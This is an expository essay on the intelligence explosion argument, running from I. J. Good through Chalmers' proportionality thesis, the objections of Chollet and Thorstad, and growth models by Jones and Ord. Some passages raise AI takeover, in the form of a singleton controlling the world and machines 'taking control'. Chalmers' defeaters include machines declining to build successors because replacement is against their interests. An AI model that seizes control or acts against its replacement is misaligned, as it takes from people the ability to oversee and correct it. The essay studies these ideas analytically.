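# The Intelligence Explosion Argument and the Prospect of a Benevolent Singleton

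## What the intelligence explosion argument claims, and the terms it uses

The intelligence explosion argument claims that once machines became better than people at designing machines, they could design still better ones, which could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would soon lag far behind. The statistician Irving John Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He described an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine would do it better than its makers could. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

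Good's original sentence also includes the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat complains that people who quote the passage nearly always leave this condition out. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat takes it to mean that Good did not expect people to work out how to control the machine themselves and thought they would have to learn it from the machine.

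Present-day writers mostly say "superintelligence" for what Good had in mind: a system that far surpasses the best humans at practically all intellectual tasks. They have also built a longer argument on his passage, which runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems reach the level of the best human researchers at designing AI systems.
2. The new systems carry out the next round of design, and progress speeds up from round to round.
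3. One system, or the group that owns it, gets far ahead of every rival.
4. That system turns its lead into control of the future and becomes a singleton, a single agent that makes the decisive choices for the whole world.
5. It uses that control well or badly.

Someone can accept the early steps of the argument and reject the later ones. For example, faster AI progress might advance several competing companies or countries together, so that none gains control. A system that did gain control might act without regard for the welfare of the people and animals under it.

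### Good and his successors

Good was one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as beliefs to revise when evidence comes in. He was also on the British code-breaking team at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, according to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009), an obituary from the university where he taught from 1967. At Bletchley he and the computing pioneer Alan Turing were already discussing intelligent machines, as Barrat recounts. Good's study of early neural networks, webs of simple artificial "neurons" that learn from examples, later moved him to write the 1965 paper. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), a report for IBM, had already described a machine that designs a better machine and so sets off an "explosion". He thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important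 thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

Three years later, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected medicine to make huge advances every month after that, until the end of disease caused overpopulation. He also wanted there to be only one such machine in the end, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed, the two machines might confer and decide to join into one, which he called a possible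 route to world government. The idea of a single benevolent decision-maker is therefore about as old as the idea of the explosion itself, although in Good's version human institutions were supposed to control the machine.

Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, and in the later paper he still thought it more likely than not that one would arrive within the twentieth century. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it unlikely. Even then, he wrote in 1962, machines would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, mostly without inspiration.

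Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat links this claim to the dangers of the time, especially the nuclear arms race, and to the idea that people had created problems only better thinking could solve. Good seems to have changed his mind later. In 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award, he wrote a short biography of himself in the third person, in which he suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". He gave international competition as the reason people could not stop the machines from taking over. The evidence for this is Barrat's account, but he quotes the biography directly and says he got a copy from Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton.

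Others had similar ideas early on. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes Turing's expectation in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and eventually take control, and a 1966 argument by Cade that nations racing to build such a machine would end up under one supreme authority. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought Good's passage to a new audience in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which made superhuman intelligence the essence of what he called the Singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky then popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues) made the explosion the central concern of a research institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton", and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*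 is the most influential treatment of what such a system might do. Companies that build AI now use these terms too. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as the university researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

### How developers make an AI system today

Good imagined one machine drawing up plans for another. In practice, a machine would have to improve on itself by doing the work that AI companies do now, which is more like running a very large laboratory than drawing up plans.

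Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a vast number of adjustable values called "weights". Developers collect a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and have the network predict each next fragment. A training program then sets the weights automatically, shifting them slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After a great many of these corrections, the network can produce grammatical text, recall facts, write computer code and do a fair amount of reasoning.

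This takes compute, meaning the computing power of many thousands of specialised chips. A single large training run can last three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note, and a mistake in the design can waste much of it. So developers experiment first, training small networks with some change to the data, structure or training method, and try to judge from the results whether the change would help at full size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs.

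A freshly trained network continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore refine it in a stage called post-training, using examples of good answers and judgements of which answers are better. For mathematics and programming, they also use another method, which has become very important. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks which attempts succeeded, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers can repeat this kind of refinement on the same model without starting a new three-month training run.

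Many copies of the finished model can then run at once, and some of them work on its successor by writing training code, setting up experiments, generating practice problems and checking results. Chan and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems. They estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at research and cost about as much to run as present ones, the chips of one leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies employ thousands today.

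Improvement can come from hardware or software. Hardware improvement means more or better chips, which take years of manufacturing and construction. Software improvement covers algorithms, data, code and training methods, and can have large effects without new chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700, or roughly 2.5 each year. Because a company can use a software improvement almost immediately, much of the current debate is about a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

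### Help, automation, acceleration and explosion

Much of the disagreement about whether an intelligence explosion has begun comes from people using the same words for at least four different claims.

The mildest claim is that AI helps with AI research. This is already true, and Chan and colleagues report that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. But people can still make most of the decisions when AI writes most of the code, so the share of code it writes is a poor measure of how much faster research goes.

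Full automation of research and development (R&D) is a much stronger claim. Cunningham and colleagues define "R&D automatability", the ability it requires, as the point where AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. A company might still employ people even if its systems could do all of its research, because habits change slowly or because the law requires it.

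Acceleration is self-sustaining when progress keeps speeding up while staff, chips and every other outside input stay constant. Suppose a company doubles its staff and chips, and its models then improve twice as fast. This acceleration is not self-sustaining, because it came from outside inputs and would stop once the hiring and buying stopped. Staff may stay constant at a number well above zero, so people can still work in the laboratory. Full automation does not guarantee acceleration, because if every new idea is harder to find than the last, a fully automated laboratory could slow down even as its researchers improve. Cunningham and colleagues criticise Good on this point because he moved straight from machines that can design better machines to an explosion that would "unquestionably" follow.

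Authors define the explosion differently. For Chan and colleagues, it is a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. For Cunningham and colleagues, it is AI capability going to infinity in finite time, which has an exact mathematical meaning. Suppose capability, on some scale, doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The total time stays below twenty-four months, however many doublings one counts, so capability would pass every finite level within two years.

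If the doubling times were instead twelve months, six, four, three, and so on, the tenth doubling would take a tenth of a year and the hundredth a hundredth. Progress would still speed up forever, but the times would no longer add up to a finite total, so capability would be finite on every date. About thirty doublings would fit into the first four years, a billionfold gain, and by then a doubling would take less than two weeks rather than a year. If outside inputs stayed constant, this would be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition, but by Cunningham and colleagues' it would be a self-sustaining acceleration without an explosion. A short burst that packed five years of progress into three months and then died out would also be an explosion only by Chan and colleagues' definition.

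The wider meaning seems more useful, because no real process reaches infinity, and finite growth can still force a society to absorb a decade of change in a year. "Singular growth" is a clearer name for the mathematical case. Some definitions are looser. Muehlhauser (2012), for example, requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, with no time limit.

"Recursive self-improvement" is used less consistently. Cunningham and colleagues found that some authors apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Other authors emphasize the feedback or the acceleration. A workable middle definition is that AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which then help more in turn, whether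 or not people still take part.

In November 2026, Dean Ball proposed a different distinction, between weak and strong recursion, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball works at OpenAI but says the newsletter represents only his own views. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. For example, smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for further railways. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. Ball says that, as far as anyone knows, this has never happened. Even humans do not qualify, because parents pass on knowledge to their children but do not design better brains for them.

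Ball sees plenty of evidence for weak recursion inside the AI companies and almost none for the strong kind. When a study shows AI systems getting better faster at well-specified tasks, he asks who specified them, and he suspects that it was very often human researchers following goals set by human managers. His distinction is about who directs the work, and it doesn't settle how fast AI improves. Ball thinks that weak recursion could bring a faster rise in AI capabilities over the coming year or so than anything seen so far.

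## Good's argument, premise by premise

Good went from machines that design better machines to an explosion in a single sentence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke that sentence into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He distinguishes three levels. "AI" in his sense is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In plain words, the argument runs:

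1. People will build human-level AI (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If human-level AI exists, AI more intelligent than any human will follow (soon after, absent defeaters).
3. If AI more intelligent than any human exists, superintelligence will follow (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. Therefore superintelligence will come (before too long, absent defeaters).

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war or an effective ban. The time words are deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. So the conclusion could be true without an intelligence explosion in the sense of years of progress packed into months. For example, it would hold if superintelligence took fifty years to develop from human-level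 AI.

### Reaching human level and passing it

Chalmers has two arguments that human-level AI is possible. One is that the brain is a machine, a complex system whose parts follow laws, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him set aside whether a machine would really understand or feel anything. A system that produced superhuman science would change the world whether or not it understood or felt anything.

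Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in response that the argument from evolution has a weakness. Intelligence might evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets, but any creature able to ask how easily it evolves would still find itself on one of them. The fact that it evolved here therefore doesn't show that it was easy. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers accepted enough of this to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rely mainly on brain simulation. Neither argument matters much to the debate today, because developers have settled on machine learning, one of the possible routes Chalmers listed, and people mostly disagree about how far it will go.

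Whether people can get from human-level AI to something more intelligent depends on the method used to create it. Chalmers requires the method to be "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems as a result. Having children is the usual way to produce human-level intelligence, but people can't produce greater intelligence by getting better at it. A simulated brain would also stay at human level, however exact the simulation became. Machine learning does seem extendible, since people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. To reject this premise, one would have to think that intelligence itself, or people's ability to create it, reaches its limit at almost exactly the human level, which would be a strange coincidence.

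### The proportionality thesis

The last step, from slightly better than human intelligence to far better, is Good's, and it works by induction. In a response to Chalmers, the philosopher Prinz (2012) says that from intelligence of some degree n, we can expect intelligence of degree n+1, and that this seems true for any n. This formulation leaves out how large each increase is, and the argument fails if the increases shrink too quickly.

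Chalmers fills the gap with what he calls the proportionality thesis, which says that if one system is more intelligent than another by some proportion, it is also better at designing intelligent systems by the same proportion. Let G be the ability to design AI systems, and give human designers a G of 1. Suppose the best system they can build has a G of 1.1. According to the thesis, a designer 10% better than people can build a system 10% better than anything people could build, so the next system has a G of 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. That system can build one with a G of 1.331, and so on. After n generations G is at least 1.1ⁿ, which passes 100 at the forty-ninth generation.

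Without the thesis, a series of improvements can continue forever and still level off. Suppose the first system is 10% better than its makers, the next is 5% better than the first, and the next 2.5% better, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine still builds a better one, as Prinz's version requires, but G never rises above about 1.21, which is about a fifth above the human level.

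The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised this objection. Chalmers replied that his definitions fix a minimum size for each step, so a series of shrinking steps doesn't count. This is logically correct, but it leaves open whether each system can take a step of the minimum size. Chalmers accepts this, and says the success of his argument may depend largely on the answer. He was a little disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on the proportionality thesis.

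A teacher in one of his audiences suggested a parody that makes the same point. A superteacher is a teacher who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. This conclusion is implausible because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because pupils' brains have limits. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't establish Good's conclusion. Anyone defending the argument has to show that designing AI differs from teaching in a way that makes an explosion possible.

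For the induction to work, the thesis has to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. The induction also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations would take nearly five centuries at ten years each, but about twelve years at three months each. Chalmers gets his "soon after" from a separate assumption, that the machines will run on hardware much faster than a brain.

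### What Chalmers allows to stop it

Some of the defeaters are circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. Others involve motivation. People might lose interest in building such systems, or prevent others from building them by legal, financial or military means. The machines might also decline to build successors, either because they were designed that way or because they conclude that being replaced is not in their interests. Chalmers thinks motivation is the most likely thing to stop the process. A single system with a strong desire to create better ones could succeed despite everyone else's reluctance if it came first, but other advanced systems might be able to block it if it came later.

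He once discussed with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the American government would try to prevent such research. They agreed that it would not, because holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power succeeded first.

The argument depends heavily on the phrase "absent defeaters". Chalmers admits that a lack of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the ability was never there. This matters for AI research, which uses enormous amounts of compute. Suppose an AI system knows how to build a much better successor but would need ten times as many chips as exist. If the shortage counts as a defeater, the argument still holds, but we can infer very little from it about what will happen.

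### What human evolution can show

The best-known attempt to give evidence for large returns is Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He treats the issue as one of investment, where the return is how much a mind improves its thinking by using its earlier gains in thinking ability. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction dies away when k is below one and grows when k is above one. In Chicago k reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

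Yudkowsky uses the uranium comparison only to show how much can depend on whether a number is above or below one, and on how quickly each round follows the last. He says it proves nothing about minds. For AI, he calls the outcome below one an "intelligence fizzle". A number just above one produces an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the whole world economy. A number well above one, with short rounds, produces an intelligence explosion.

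Yudkowsky expects an explosion mainly because of the history of human evolution. Natural selection works blindly, through random mutation and recombination. If brains had quickly become harder to improve, each gain should have taken far longer than the one before. Yudkowsky sees no sign of this, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. Steady selection pressure therefore seems to have produced steady or slightly rising returns. A mind that improved itself would supply its own pressure, which would increase as it got smarter, so it should improve faster and faster. He thinks such a system would either get stuck early, because its own improvements were too small, or break through and accelerate.

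Yudkowsky also has an argument from brain size, which he summed up in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the institute he founded, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Brain tissue is a burden on an animal, so natural selection should add more only while the benefits outweigh that burden. Hominid brains kept growing for a few million years. Yudkowsky infers that additional brain tissue was becoming more valuable over that time, presumably because better neural "software" was making better use of it.

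The hominid fossil record is decent evidence against the worry that intelligence becomes drastically harder to improve somewhere just below the human level. It is much weaker evidence about machines, because it shows what natural selection achieved, whereas the proportionality thesis is about what a designer can achieve. The record also ends at the human level, and the thesis has to hold from there upward. There is also a selection effect, since even if most lineages run into diminishing returns and ours happened not to, ours would still be the one studying its own fossils.

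Part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from culture, our ability to pass on knowledge and build on it. Yudkowsky himself asks how much of the gap is a one-time gain of this kind. If much of it is, the hominid record doesn't show a trend that machines could continue, especially since today's systems already learn from much of what people have written down. He also calls his comparison of the evolutionary intervals "incredibly oversimplified".

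His case that there is room above human intelligence seems stronger. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and we write computer programs with brains that evolved for making bows and arrows. It would be surprising if the first species barely able to do computer science were close to the best possible at it. But this doesn't show how fast anything could reach higher levels of intelligence.

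### Chollet's objection: no mind improves alone

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, rejected the whole argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". As MIRI quotes him, he held that intelligence is always part of a wider system of body, upbringing, culture and tools. Children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, do not develop human intelligence. A brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have had few words and no writing to think with. Improving the brain alone would therefore be like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory and expecting more finished goods.

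Chalmers answered similar objections by pointing out that if bodies and culture are essential, engineers can build robots, surround them with other intelligent systems or simulate an environment. This would take more resources, but the argument would otherwise still hold. MIRI adds that a machine could need some experience without needing a lot of it. It might learn in three days what takes a person thirty years.

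Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem is true, but "all possible problems" includes worlds with no patterns. MIRI uses coin flips to show how one method can be more general than another. One method always gives heads a probability of 73%. A more general method starts without a preference and learns from the flips, so after four heads in a row it gives tails a probability of one in six. It soon does nearly as well as the fixed rule on a 73% coin, and far better on a 7% coin. A person is more general still, because a person can notice that the flips are repeating heads, tails, tails. None of these methods beats chance on a truly random sequence, but our world is full of regularities, so some minds are more general than others in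 it.

Chollet also argued that if brainpower were decisive, people with extraordinary IQs would solve the great unsolved problems and take over the world. MIRI replies that humans are all very similar. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. Human limits are also weak evidence about machine limits. No person could invent the whole art of Go alone and then beat the masters, but the program AlphaGo Zero did it in three days by playing against itself.

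The Go example refutes the idea that human variation sets the bounds for machines, but it is weaker evidence about research. Go has exact rules, a program can play millions of games at very little cost, and every game ends with a clear result. Many experiments in AI research take weeks and large numbers of chips, and the results can be ambiguous. Even MIRI expects only a partial gain from faster thinking. It guesses that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress only fifty times faster.

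Chollet's objection doesn't seem to prove that an intelligence explosion is impossible, but he was right that improvement doesn't happen inside a single mind. AI companies improve their systems through a large organisation with chips, data, staff and experiments, and a model that wrote better code would still depend on all of it. This counts against the idea of a lone mind rewriting itself, but not against a laboratory whose AI systems improve the laboratory, although any part that doesn't improve could slow the rest down.

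### Thorstad's objection: the growth needs more evidence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. As he reads it, the hypothesis requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Such growth is very unusual, so he thinks anyone who predicts it needs unusually strong evidence.

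Thorstad cites population as a warning against assuming that fast growth will continue. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but the forecasts he cites have it levelling off at around 11 billion. He expects AI progress to slow down as well, because good ideas get harder to find, one slow component can hold up a whole process, and energy and the laws of physics set limits.

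Thorstad's last reason is the most relevant to proportionality. Leading chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey that found exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. If intelligence rises that slowly with its inputs, exponential growth in intelligence would require inputs that grow faster than exponentially.

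Chalmers gave little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He argued that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can be the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show that returns stay high over dozens of generations. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still designed no computers. And it isn't obvious that the difference between Turing and an average person was small.

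Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Bostrom, who argued partly from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Bostrom's calculation assumed roughly constant research effort, but the industry had to keep increasing it to maintain the pace.

These criticisms of the evidence seem largely right, but it is less clear how much they rule out. Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The abstract of the published paper calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend. He also concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. So there could still be a burst of several years' progress in a few months, which then fades. Diminishing returns also don't settle the matter by themselves, because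 the number of AI researchers would be growing at the same time, perhaps fast enough to make up for them.

### Whether there is a scale to climb

The induction also assumes that intelligence is something one can have more or less of, which many people doubt. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against treating intelligence as a single linear quantity. If AI has an unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses, even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that seem obvious to us. Such failures would not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, nor would an excellent IQ score show that it is good at anything besides the test.

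Chalmers anticipated the problem and restated his argument without relying on the concept of intelligence. His version requires an ability that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can build systems with even more. Programming ability might be an example. It also requires this ability to be connected to others that people care about. The connection can be loose, as long as a large gain in the first ability brings at least some gain in the others. If both conditions hold, the first ability grows explosively and the others increase with it.

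This version is better, but it needs separate evidence for each connection between abilities. An explosion in programming ability might also improve mathematical ability but do little for diplomacy or practical wisdom. Chalmers suggests that an ability that doesn't follow directly might follow indirectly. For example, being good at design probably doesn't make a system happy, but it might make the system better at creating happy systems, if it chose to. Measurement also remains a problem, because a gain that looks proportionate on one scale can look like a shrinking one on another, such as a logarithmic scale.

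### Other routes to superintelligence

A recent account from Google DeepMind sets the bar for superintelligence in a different place. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people. They start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI at about the human level, and discuss four routes from there:

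- scaling up the methods that produced AGI;
- a shift to a new paradigm of AI;
- large collectives of AI agents, from which superintelligence emerges;
- recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research.

Several of these could happen at once, and only the last is Good's. The others could produce superintelligence even if the proportionality thesis were false. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. Together, these increase "effective compute" roughly tenfold each year. Ten years of such growth would multiply it by ten billion. In principle, that is enough to run ten billion copies of an AI system for every copy that can run today, which is more copies than there are people. They stress that each figure is uncertain.

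Greater numbers and speed might therefore produce much of the advance that Good expected from ever-better designs. Chalmers made a similar point when he imagined a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses over five years. Even if such a being thought no better than a very good physicist at any given moment, its abilities would still far exceed ours.

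Genewein and colleagues are cautious about recursive improvement. They call sustained growth towards infinity a strong assumption and note that growth in nature usually follows an S-shaped curve, speeding up and then levelling off. Nobody knows where the levelling off would begin for automated AI research. They also cite a finding that performance on many tests has recently improved faster than linearly over time. This doesn't refute Thorstad, because if effective compute grows tenfold each year, capability can rise quickly from year to year while each extra unit of compute adds less and less.

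### The claim that survives

The remaining part of Good's argument is a conditional claim. If AI systems become better than people at all of AI research, if each generation can improve on the last by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly, and if nobody stops them and there are enough chips, then the ability to do AI research will rise far above the human level, and closely related abilities will rise too. Chollet's and Thorstad's best points don't refute this claim, because they are reasons to doubt that its conditions will hold.

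Good's argument depends mostly on the size of the improvements. Building human-level AI, and then something a little better, does not require a long chain of self-improvement, and superintelligence in DeepMind's sense might come from scale alone. An intelligence explosion requires gains that hold up from one generation to the next, and short generations. Good called the explosion unquestionable, but neither condition follows from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. The evidence from hominid brains and early computers is too indirect to show how well gains would hold up in AI research or how long each generation would take.

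## When self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

Whether automated AI research speeds up depends on whether the growing number of AI researchers makes up for ideas getting harder to find. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones introduced an equation for weighing these two effects in technological progress generally. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains how recent models of an intelligence explosion build on this equation and argues that these models make growth to infinity look easier than it is.

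### Jones's equation with AI systems as the researchers

In Jones's equation, A is the level of technology and L is the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which technology improves, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most one, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) is greater than zero, because ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, the percentage growth that the same researchers achieve falls by about a quarter each time technology doubles. With a constant number of researchers, percentage growth would therefore keep slowing. Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially because it allowed the population to grow, which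 supplied more researchers.

For AI, A can stand for software efficiency, meaning how much work AI systems get out of a given amount of compute. Suppose AI systems can do all of the research as well as people can. Research labour is then L = C × A, where C is the compute available for research, because twice the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

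dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

If compute stays fixed, the outcome depends on p. When p is above one, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, and efficiency in the model reaches infinity at a definite date. When p is exactly one, growth is exponential, with every doubling taking the same time. When p is below one, each doubling takes longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues state the same threshold in percentages: progress accelerates if a 1% gain in efficiency raises the speed of improvement by more than 1%.

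The exponent p is above one exactly when λ is greater than β, which is also when the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above one. The ratio r is easier to interpret, because if research effort keeps doubling at a steady pace, efficiency eventually doubles r times for each doubling of effort. Ord uses r for the exponent p, which can cause confusion because the two values can differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, for example, p is 1.2 but r as defined here is 1.5.

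### Two worked cases

Suppose the first doubling in the efficiency of AI software takes six months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that efficiency was already doubling roughly this often with human researchers. The figure is a compromise between about eight months for training AI systems and about four months for running them.

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce but also makes new ideas harder to find. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 and the harder ideas multiply it by 0.76. The growth rate therefore rises by about 15%, and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the two values are swapped, the factors are 1.32 and 0.66, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last.

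| | Accelerating case (r = 1.5) | Fading case (r = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5th doubling | 3.4 months | 10.4 months |
| 11th doubling | 1.5 months | 24 months |
| First 10 doublings together | 35 months | 121 months |
| First 20 doublings together | 43 months | 605 months |

Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in efficiency, would take five years at a constant six months each. In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to about 46 months however many doublings one counts, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite less than a year after the tenth doubling. In the fading case, the same thousandfold increase takes about ten years, so a fading process can produce large changes before it becomes slow.

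The two cases look very different because r is far from one in both. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that any p even slightly above one leads to infinite growth at some finite date, but that date moves further away as p approaches one. With λ = 0.51 and β = 0.49, for example, the same six-month first doubling leads to infinity only after about 36 years. After ten doublings, the next would still take more than five months, so the growth would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary exponential. Forethought thinks r is probably above one for AI software, but its estimate relies on many simplifying assumptions.

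The equation also assumes that λ and β are constant. Cunningham and colleagues think it more likely that they will change, producing "growth spurts" that accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute at all, the total would fall only by half. Some components also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. So r could be above one while AI systems make the improvements they are good at finding, and fall below one afterwards.

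### Why the length of each round matters

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, with every small gain in efficiency speeding up research immediately. In practice, an improvement helps only after an experiment has finished, a new model has trained and the laboratory has started using it. Ord compares this to a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps that are usually too short to notice, whereas the steps in AI research can last months or years.

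Ord calls the length of one round of self-improvement the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum above zero, capability can't reach infinity by any fixed date, however large the gains. Only a finite number of rounds fit before that date, and each adds a finite amount.

Capability can remain finite at every date even if its doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero. Suppose every generation takes six months, and the first multiplies capability by 2, the second by 4, the third by 16, the fourth by 256, and so on. The average doubling time within each generation falls from six months to three, then to one and a half, then to about three weeks. If each of these figures were the length of a single doubling, capability would become infinite within a year. But each generation after the first contains several doublings and still takes six months, so capability is 8 times its starting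 level after one year and 32,768 times after two.

To allow for generations of different lengths, let Tₙ be the duration of round n and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. Ord's theorem is that capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if:

ΣTₙ converges, and ΣΔAₙ diverges to +∞

The first condition means that infinitely many rounds would take a finite total time. Rounds that each take half as long as the last meet this condition, but rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ months and so on do not. The second condition means that the total gain grows without limit. Gains can shrink from round to round, as long as they don't shrink too quickly. Both conditions must hold, however easily one of them is met.

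Ord concludes, correctly, that growth to infinity depends mostly on shortening the rounds, but his theorem is a poor guide to which process would be faster in practice. In one of his examples, each round multiplies capability A by 2^A, and the rounds last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ months and so on. In another, the rounds add only 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on to capability, but their lengths shrink very slightly faster. Only the second process ever reaches infinity, and it takes more than eight years. If both start with a capability of 1, the first reaches a number more than 600 digits long in just over two months, when the second has reached about 3.

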